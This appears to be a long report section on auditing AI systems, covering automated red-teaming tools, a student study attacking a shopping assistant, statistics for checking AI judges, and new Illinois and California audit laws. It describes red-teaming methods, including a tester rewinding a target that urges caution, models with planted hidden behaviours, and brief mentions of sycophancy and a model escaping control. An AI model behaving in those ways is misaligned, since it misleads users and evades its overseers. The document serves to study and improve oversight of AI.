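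Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit in which the tester plays a user at the start of a manic episode, who hasn't slept for two days and wants help to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. The tester writes the target model's hidden instructions and the user's messages, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If the target urges caution, the tester can return to an earlier point and try a milder request, and the target keeps no memory of the abandoned attempt. A judge then reads every branch and scores each type of behaviour from 1 to 10, citing the messages that support the score.

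The judge also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the scenario was plausible and whether the tester got stuck repeating itself. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises people to look at these scores first and, if any are poor, to check the transcript by hand. It also recommends relying more on differences between runs than on the scores themselves, but only if the runs used the same scoring rules.

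Bloom, another free tool from Anthropic, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models analyse the description, write scenarios, act them out and score the transcripts. Another model writes a report on the whole set. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom to produce tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models in only a few days.

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom by instructing models to behave oddly in ten ways and comparing them with unaltered versions. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model turned out to do just as much. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. That is encouraging, but the transcripts covered 12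 behaviours, or about three each, so they provide little evidence of the judge's accuracy on any one behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying its mistakes.

The choice of tester can matter as much as the choice of judge. A model instructed to become steadily more peppy scored about six points higher than its normal version when Claude Opus 4.1 was the tester, but the gap was one point when GPT-5 was the tester. An audit that finds no fault may therefore mean that the system is sound or that the tester was bad at provoking the fault.

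### Seventy-one auditors and a shopping assistant

Park and colleagues ran the most direct study of how to divide an audit between people and AI. They consulted three industry practitioners over four months and then assigned each task to people, AI or both. Three of the eight researchers work for eBay, which has an interest in auditing shopping assistants.

| Task | Division of work |
|---|---|
| Think up test messages | Assisted: AI suggests messages, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
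| Read replies and decide what to try next | Reserved for the auditor |
| Spot failures | Assisted: AI flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Write the report | Assisted: AI writes a draft, and the auditor edits and submits it |
| Group the findings from many audits | Automated |
| Decide which findings matter | Reserved for the company's staff |

In February 2026, 71 students at an American university tried to make a simulated shopping assistant fail. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with AI helpers, and about half of them started with the helpers.

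The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. In total, the students succeeded in 11 of 248 attempts alone and 51 of 310 with help. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way.

With the AI's suggestions, the average student also tried more kinds of attack (3.3, compared with 2.5 without help) and covered more types of product. As a group, however, the students had already tried every kind of attack on the list without help. The AI mostly spread known ideas to more people, which is useful for a small team but may add less to a large and varied one.

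Some students felt that the suggestions had also steered them. Six said they were drawn towards the AI's examples, and one of these had started writing messages in the same style. In the assisted session, 33 students sent only AI-written messages, 21 sent only their own and 17 mixed the two.

In the later steps, the students changed little of what the AI produced. The AI flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. The student's category for the failure matched the AI's in 264 of those 275, and the severity matched in 222. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

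Close agreement with the AI doesn't prove that the students were deferring to it, since the AI may have been right. They also didn't accept everything. They counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they seem to have kept the AI's labels for many attacks that they had judged unsuccessful.

A bigger problem is that students judged success themselves, and those with help had already seen the AI's assessment. Students rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Even messages that students wrote themselves were marked successful more often in the assisted session (12.9% compared with 4.4%). Students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, or its flags may have made them more willing to call an answer a failure. Park and colleagues recommend having experts score the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help. Until someone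 does this, the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% is good evidence that the helpers changed what auditors reported, but weaker evidence that they more than tripled the number of real faults found.

The study also covers only one setting. The shopping assistant was a simulation, most attacks consisted of a single message, and the students had all the helpers at once, so each helper's separate effect is unknown. The helpers and the assistant ran on the same family of models, Google's Gemini 2.5, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

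### What practitioners needed before acting

In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail and showed them the students' findings. The interviewees made practical requests, although four people from one industry can't represent the field.

They wanted to know what the auditors had tested as well as what had failed, since five failures in six attempts is more worrying than five in 500. They wanted to see how the auditors had reached each finding. They also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair, which requires a record of the full conversation and the version of every model involved.

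Their priorities differed. One started with the most severe failures and another with the most common type. A third would report privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. An automated summary that ranks findings in one fixed order would therefore suit some of them badly.

The practitioners also took on a new duty, checking the auditing tools. One described the change as, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." They asked when the attack methods were last updated and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive.

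### Checking an automated judge against people

People who manage these tools need to know how often the judge is wrong. The simplest measure, the share of answers on which it agrees with people, can be misleading. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a test set in which 90% of the answers are good. A judge that passes everything would be 90% accurate but would never catch a bad answer.

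It is better to measure the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of real failures it catches) and *specificity* (the share of good answers it clears) separately. Suppose people have labelled a sample of the medical assistant's answers, and the judge caught 80% of the failures and cleared 98% of the good answers. The judge then scores 10,000 new answers and flags 3% of them.

The 3% is not the failure rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the failures the judge missed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians published in 1978:

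true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. The expected numbers are:

| | Real failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Cleared | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

About two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the judge correctly passes 98% of the good answers, because good answers are much more common than bad ones. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate overall (98.7% compared with 97.8%).

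Uncorrected figures also understate improvement. If the developer halves the true failure rate, the share of flagged answers falls only from 3% to 2.5%, because the false alarms continue.

The corrected figure can also change a lot with a small error in the judge's specificity. If the specificity is really 97%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags, and the estimated failure rate would be zero. If it is 99%, the estimate would be 2.5%. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 2.8% if the auditor measured the judge on 100 failures and 500 good answers, and from about 0.6% to 2.0% with 5,000 good answers.

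At that point the judge no longer saves work. If people labelled 5,100 random answers without the judge, they would get a narrower interval, from about 1.0% to 1.6%. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge gives more precise results than people alone only under some conditions. Here it is less precise because its false alarms outnumber the real failures.

The judge is still useful for deciding which answers people should read. Reviewers could label all 300 answers it flagged and a random 1,000 of the 9,700 it cleared. Suppose they confirm 103 of the flags and find three failures among the 1,000 cleared answers. Scaling up the three gives about 29 missed failures, for an estimated total of 132, or 1.3% of the 10,000 answers, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 1.9%. At two minutes each, the 1,300 labels would take around 43 hours and give the auditor 106 real failures to study.

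Lee and colleagues' correction still works if failures are more common in the new answers than in the labelled sample. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and a new version of the assistant may fail in ways that the judge is worse at spotting.

People also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the human labels are wrong, the auditor is measuring how well the judge agrees with people rather than how often it is right. An auditor who knows the people's error rates can make a further correction, provided that people and the judge make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if people see the judge's answer before giving their own.

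### Which decisions people should keep

Proposals for human oversight usually have people set the criteria, label a blind sample, review severe or disputed cases, overrule the AI when necessary, sign the report and retest the tools. Research on how people treat machine advice suggests that some of these tasks offer much better protection than others.

People have to set the audit criteria before anyone sees the AI's output, because the output can change what they take a category to mean. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of 200 quotations, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. An auditor's count of unsafe answers could rise in a similar way even if the audited system hasn't changed. It therefore helps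 to include worked examples in the criteria. It also helps to have people read a sample of the scenarios, because Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of scenario writer strongly affected how politically slanted the test questions were.

**Labelling a blind sample** is the proposal with the strongest support. In the same study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against labels from people working alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score rose even though the model had not improved and each human label was a majority vote of five people. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

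The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quotation when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, although the assisted group also had an extra question to answer. So blind labelling may take no longer than reviewing. Clinicians checking doses might be harder to sway than these labellers, who were not experts and had a subjective task, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and they help mainly when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

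**Reviewing only severe and disputed cases** is a sensible use of limited time, but people then see only the cases the AI selects. In the example above, someone who read only flagged answers would find none of the 25 missed failures. One AI system can also limit what another sees. *AuditBench* (2026) tests audit methods on models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours. In one set-up, Petri produced about 318 transcripts per model, and an AI investigator could open only the 50 that a judge had rated most concerning or bizarre, so it would miss a revealing transcript that the judge ranked lower. The obvious protection is to review a random sample of cleared cases as well.

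Disagreement between several judges is a useful warning. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three models from different companies scored every transcript. Agreement is less reassuring, because two models can make the same mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (0.62) than either model's labels matched those of people working alone (0.44 and 0.47).

People may have the power to overrule the AI but rarely use it, particularly if it means extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. An audit tool should therefore make rejecting a finding as easy as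 accepting it, and the auditor should not choose only AI enthusiasts as reviewers.

Besides deferring too much to machines, people also reject machine advice that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the ship's correct identification of it as civilian. In an audit where two-thirds of the flags are false, reviewers may start dismissing the real ones too. Kahn and colleagues found that 236 American military cadets relied on an algorithm's advice more appropriately than similar members of the public. Training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. Recording both verdicts when a person and the AI disagree, as Park and colleagues' system does, at least lets someone else check who was right.

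**Signing the report.** A signature establishes who is responsible, but it is less clear that signing makes people read more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance seems to vary with accountability, among other things, but Beck and colleagues found that paying people a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. If auditors submit 150 of 160 drafts unchanged, their signatures alone are weak evidence that they checked anything. It would be more informative if the signer stated how many transcripts people read, how many they labelled blind and how often they overruled the judge.

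Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. The best available answer is to test AI auditors on systems with known faults and count how many they find, as Gupta and colleagues did. Faults that researchers plant through instructions may be easier to detect than faults that arise in training, so a good result is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an auditor.

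Auditors need to repeat these tests even after changes that look like improvements. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to a codebase sometimes made Petri's tester worse at bringing out the behaviour it was testing for. Giving the tester transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit.

The people who review an AI judge's verdicts also need to be tested. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found people make more errors of over-reliance when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate AI judge could therefore make its reviewers less alert. Adding some known mistakes to the verdicts would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

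### The case for more automation

Much of this evidence can also support giving people less to do. The students working alone in Park and colleagues' study rarely succeeded, and people labelling the same quotations in Schroeder and colleagues' study often disagreed. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, would have been impossible by hand. Automated tests can also run before every update, including small ones like those that caused problems for OpenAI and xAI. They also spare people from reading the worst material.

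*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall results. If reviewers accept nearly everything, approving each decision takes up their time and creates a false sense of security. It would probably be better to let the AI finish routine findings without approval and have reviewers use the saved hours to label cases without seeing the AI's findings, which can show how often those findings are wrong.

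This argument works best for failures that are frequent and easy to define, such as wrong prices or broken links. A judge's error rate on these is easy to measure, and its mistakes are usually easy to correct. The argument is much weaker for rare and serious harms. An auditor with only five confirmed cases of dangerous medical advice can't estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. Even if the judge caught all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 55% (0.55^5 ≈ 5%). In such cases people have to keep reading outputs themselves, and should do so before seeing the judge's results.

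## Which laws require audits, and who checks the auditors?

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that will make some AI companies hire independent auditors. Illinois will require yearly safety audits of the largest developers from 2028. California will require audits of some chatbots that children use, with the first due by January 2029, and will make auditors register with the state from that date. None of these laws requires a bias audit like New York City's.

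### Illinois and the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, officially titled the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to be audited if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small firm that builds a CV screener on one of these models doesn't need an audit under the act.

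From January 2028 these developers must publish a framework describing how they manage *catastrophic risk*, and follow it. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

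This definition leaves out bias. A model that marked down women's CVs in a million job applications would cause no deaths and damage no property, so its developer could do nothing about it and still get a clean report from the Illinois auditor.

The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that experts will spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. The auditor can check that the tests took place, that the right people approved the release and that the published summary matches the results. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether two weeks was long enough, so a developer that promises less may find it easier to pass.

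Two requirements place some limits on this. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. Still, METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report addressed the harder question of whether the company's conclusion about the risk was right.

The audit does not cover the Act's requirements to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and not to punish whistleblowers, because these are in other sections. The auditor will look at incidents only indirectly, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

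### What the Illinois auditor and the public can see

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have employed or contracted with people who know about the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones).

The auditor gets all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This is at least grey-box access, but the Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor access to the models.

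Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Yet the Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, but otherwise officials could miss important evidence, as readers of the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report did.

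The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. These penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report faces none under the Act. Readers get some information to help them judge the auditor, since the report must describe its methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

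Illinois has avoided one problem that made compliance with New York City's law hard to check. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then compare the list with the published audits to see which developers' audits are missing. A developer that never files won't be on the list, but few companies are this large and most are well known.

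The first audit reports may take a while, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before that day to find and fix problems early. They also note that similar laws for large developers in California and New York don't require an audit.

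### California and chatbots for children

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

It covers *companion chatbots*, roughly those that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Most of its safety rules start in July 2027. The final text, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires companies that let children use such chatbots to take reasonable measures against a long list of harms. The harms include encouraging disordered eating, which is close to what Tessa did. They also include claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in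 a child and discouraging the child from taking breaks.

Each company must get an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases its chatbot if that is later, and another every two years after that. It also needs one before releasing a substantial update if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Combining a fixed schedule with a trigger is sensible, but the trigger depends on the company noticing the risk. A company that misjudged an update, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o, might conclude that it didn't need an audit.

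The law comes closer to covering bias than the Illinois one does. Its list of harms includes discrimination that violates state or federal law, and the company's risk assessment must summarise any evaluation of each harm. An auditor might therefore ask whether a chatbot gives worse help to children who write in a dialect. But the difference would count as a listed harm only if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, and the law doesn't specify a test or threshold.

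The audit mainly concerns policies and internal controls. The auditor must describe the company's safeguards and document the tests of whether they work, but doesn't have to run new tests, so an audit could meet the law's requirements without the auditor using the chatbot.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Companies that let children use companion chatbots; those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
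| How often | Yearly from 2028 | First by January 2029, then every two years and before some updates |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | Compliance with rules on child safety |
| Bias | Not covered | Unlawful discrimination against children who use the chatbot |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary |
| What the state receives | Redacted report | Summary; the report, with possible redactions, if the Attorney General has cause to request it |

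The exemption for smaller companies could cover many businesses that specialise in companion chatbots. A company can also avoid the audit by keeping children off its service, but must then explain publicly how it checks users' ages.

Legislators made the audits less frequent and less public as the bill progressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analysed an earlier version that required annual audits and reporting by the Attorney General. In *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release issued after the final vote, the bill's sponsors promised audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". This overstates the requirement, because the Attorney General receives a summary written by the company. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

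The possible fines are much larger than in Illinois. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring a fine of up to $50 million. It isn't clear how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit.

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot isn't automatically covered, but it can be audited as part of a designated service, as Grok can through X, and a chatbot that searches the web could qualify as a search engine. The audits examine how a service manages risks such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They could therefore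 cover discrimination by a chatbot, but they don't require any particular bias test.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require any company to get an audit. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, together with a related law, SB 813.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The child safety audits clearly qualify. A university lab that sends a chatbot pairs of CVs probably doesn't need to register, because it tests outputs rather than internal controls. METR's reviews are harder to classify,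 because California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the state's Government Operations Agency its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and an outline of its methods. The outline must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, which would include a claim that an automated judge is accurate. The auditor may redact trade secrets.

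The law sets no exam or minimum qualification for registration. An auditing firm must make sure that each audit team has the necessary skills between its members, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering the firm. The register is therefore more like a directory than a licensing system, and the agency's website must say prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. Auditors must also display their registration numbers in their advertisements, but the law doesn't require the disclaimer there, so some customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality.

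### The independence rules

A registered auditor can't audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.

Auditors also can't evaluate their own work. A firm that designed the medical assistant's filter couldn't audit that filter. This rule may be hard to apply to repeat audits, because the law expects auditors to describe measures that would fix the problems they find. If the company adopts those measures, the auditor will be examining its own suggestions the next year. Giving general advice probably wouldn't break the rule, but designing a fix in detail might.

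An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran the filter until March would have to wait until the following March, but someone who left the sales department last week could start at once. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in its audit.

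### The report, the records and complaints

The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and which measures would fix any deficiencies. It must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law.

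The section on gaps could be the most useful part of the audit report, because a Californian auditor would have to disclose weaknesses such as the irrelevant test data in some of New York City's audits. But the auditor would have to disclose them only to the company that hired it. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so outsiders see only what other laws make public.

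Auditors must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years. These records would let an investigator reconstruct the audit after a disaster, if the auditor also recorded which version of the system it examined.

Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before being removed, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fines of its own.

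The agency's power to investigate an auditor begins when it receives a complaint. New York City's enforcement also relied on complaints and received very few. Complaints about auditors may be rarer still, because a company that has received a favourable audit report has no reason to complain and the public usually can't see the report. The auditor's own employees are most likely to know about a bad audit, but they may not report it unless they trust the law to protect them. The agency could learn much more by examining a random sample of audit reports each year, but the law doesn't require it to.

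### The separate route for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms also have to register, but they count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's existing ones. These include the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and its standards for attestation, which means formally reporting on whether someone else's claims are accurate. An accountant who follows these rules also meets the report requirements if the report covers the same subjects.

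If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Board has long experience of disciplining accountants, but it is less likely to be able to judge whether a chatbot was tested well.

CalMatters lists the Board among the bill's opponents, along with the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups. The list doesn't give dates, so the Board may have objected before legislators added the separate route in August 2026. Supporters included Anthropic, the auditing firm A-LIGN and the children's group Common Sense Media. Anthropic and A-LIGN have a commercial interest in how the state regulates auditors.

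### What changed from the earlier drafts

The final law is weaker than the 2025 drafts in some respects and stronger in others.

| Subject | 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Taking a job with the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a recent employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months only for people with material responsibility for the subject |
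| Description of methods | Detailed enough for outsiders to judge, with documents to support claims of accuracy | Names of standards and the basis for any claims, with trade secrets redacted |
| False statements in reports | Explicitly banned if material and deliberate | No specific ban |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Banned |
| Gaps in the audit | No duty to describe them | Auditor must describe them |
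| Misconduct | Agency collects reports and shares them | Agency can also investigate and remove the auditor |

The shorter ban on taking jobs with audited companies is the most worrying change. Under the final law, a lead auditor can sign a favourable report and apply to the same company a few days later. Dropping the detailed description of methods is also a loss, because it would have let outsiders compare auditors before any scandal. The final definition is probably broader, though, than the 2025 draft's, which covered only audits required by state law, and few laws required them.

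### A gap before registration begins

SB 1119, the child safety law, contains two versions of its section on audits, and which one applies depends on AB 1405. One version, written in case AB 1405 failed, bars the auditor and the audited company from having a financial interest in each other, bars payment that depends on the result, and requires the lead auditor to sign the report under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027, so the other version, which leaves out these independence rules, should apply.

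Legislators presumably thought AB 1405 covered the same issues. But its independence rules apply to registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2029, also the deadline for the first child safety audits of existing chatbots. Unless the register opens early, a company that has its audit done in 2028 could hire an auditor bound by neither set of detailed rules. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but it wouldn't define independence. AB 1405 also lacks the perjury clause and an explicit ban on paying auditors based on the result, so some of the protection won't return in 2029.

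The legislature could fix this quite easily by applying the independence rules to every child safety audit from the start.

### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates another kind of checker, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO). The Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate IVOs by January 2028. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), IVOs are bodies that the agency recognises as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying suitable measures and methods for doing so. The agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each IVO will report annually, starting at least a year after its designation.

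An auditor can join the AB 1405 register by supplying the required information. SB 813 is closer to a real check on quality, because an IVO has to persuade the agency of its expertise. But the summary includes no duty for developers to hire an IVO, so it isn't clear how much work IVOs will get.

Under an early draft, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year periods. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. Developers would have had a strong reason to hire one, because if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

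If a certified AI medical assistant had recommended a fatal dose, the patient's family could still have sued and won, because the presumption was *rebuttable*, meaning that sufficient evidence could overcome it. How much difference the presumption would have made is debatable, since people who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway. The developer could at least have used the certificate in its defense.

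This kind of protection could encourage developers to accept outside checks voluntarily, but developers might look for the most lenient certifier. An injured person would then face a presumption based on a weak audit. The draft required the system to be certified at the time of the injury, but a certificate could still have been valid after an update that made the system dangerous.

The legislature's summary of the final law doesn't include this presumption. Legislators also dropped a later plan for a state AI standards commission and gave the work to the agency.

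Lawmakers outside California are also considering IVOs. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license IVOs and require large developers to hire them for audits. Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study whether such a system would work. A federal licence would be a stronger check than California's register, because the government could refuse a weak auditor before it did any harm.

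Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules if it finds that the federal requirements, including those on audits, are substantially equivalent or stricter. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so developers may have to plan for both state and federal rules.

### Checking the certifiers

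International standards offer a way to check auditors without a new law. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. A company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. It adds to an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind.

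Under this system, a national accreditation body assesses the certification body, which assesses the company. The accreditation body can watch auditors at work and suspend a certification body that falls short, so, unlike California's agency, it doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

However, the certificate covers how the company manages its AI, much like the governance audits described at the start. A company could have a well-run process for correcting biased results and still have a biased chatbot, because the standard sets no maximum gap between groups. An auditor may list such an accreditation when it registers in California, but the law doesn't require one.

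### Can a state register a profession that barely exists?

One objection to California's AB 1405 is that it registers auditors before anyone has agreed what a good audit is. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some aren't. Without agreed standards, a register could make weak audits look official. It could also favour large accounting firms, which already have the rules and paperwork that the law recognises, over small technical groups that may be better at testing models.

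New York City's experience gives this objection some weight, because registering the city's auditors wouldn't have settled which groups they should compare or what counted as a "pass".

Supporters can reply that most of AB 1405 doesn't depend on technical standards. Rules against auditors checking their own work, hiding gaps in their evidence or destroying their records don't require an agreed measure of chatbot safety. SB 813's working groups should also start identifying standards before registration becomes compulsory in 2029, and the agency may adopt further professional rules for auditors. Agreed standards could take a long time, and if the law waited for them, companies would go on buying audits from anyone who offered them.

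The reply is convincing about independence and record-keeping but less convincing about competence. If an auditor tests a chatbot with 200 easy questions and finds no problems, the agency will struggle to call this misconduct when no standard requires more.

In a 2024 paper on *audit standards boards*, David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent board to develop methods for auditing AI and keep revising them. They argued that writing fixed standards could be harmful, because the technology changes quickly and many inconsistent standards would compete. Their proposal drew on how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting are governed. They wanted audits to cover the whole development process as well as the finished product.

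A board could, for instance, require auditors to use fresh test questions once developers had learned the old ones, or to report an automated judge's errors separately for each group. But it would need experts who don't depend on the companies or auditors that its rules affect, and such experts are scarce. It would also need access to past audits to see which methods had missed serious faults. California's ten-year records would be a good source, but AB 1405 doesn't give such a board the right to see them.

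## Do pay, appointment and access change what auditors report?

In most AI audits, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, defines the scope and controls most of the evidence. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how this affects AI auditors. But in a good experiment on pollution auditors in India, changing who chose, paid and checked them cut false reports by about 80%.

### A favourable report with no false statement

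An honest auditor can write a misleading report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the company behind the medical assistant commissions an audit of only English text conversations with adults. The audit would leave out children's doses, which the assistant handles badly. The company supplies logs from a quiet month, reads the draft and fixes the two worst examples before the report comes out. If the results are still embarrassing, the company may be free not to publish them.

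The choice of auditor matters too. Say five honest firms would each test the assistant a little differently, and each has a 30% chance of concluding that it meets the claim. If the company gets a trial result from all five and publishes only the best, its chance of having a pass to publish is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

This assumes that the five results are independent, which probably overstates the chance, but it would usually be well above 30% even if the results were correlated. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors in this way, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

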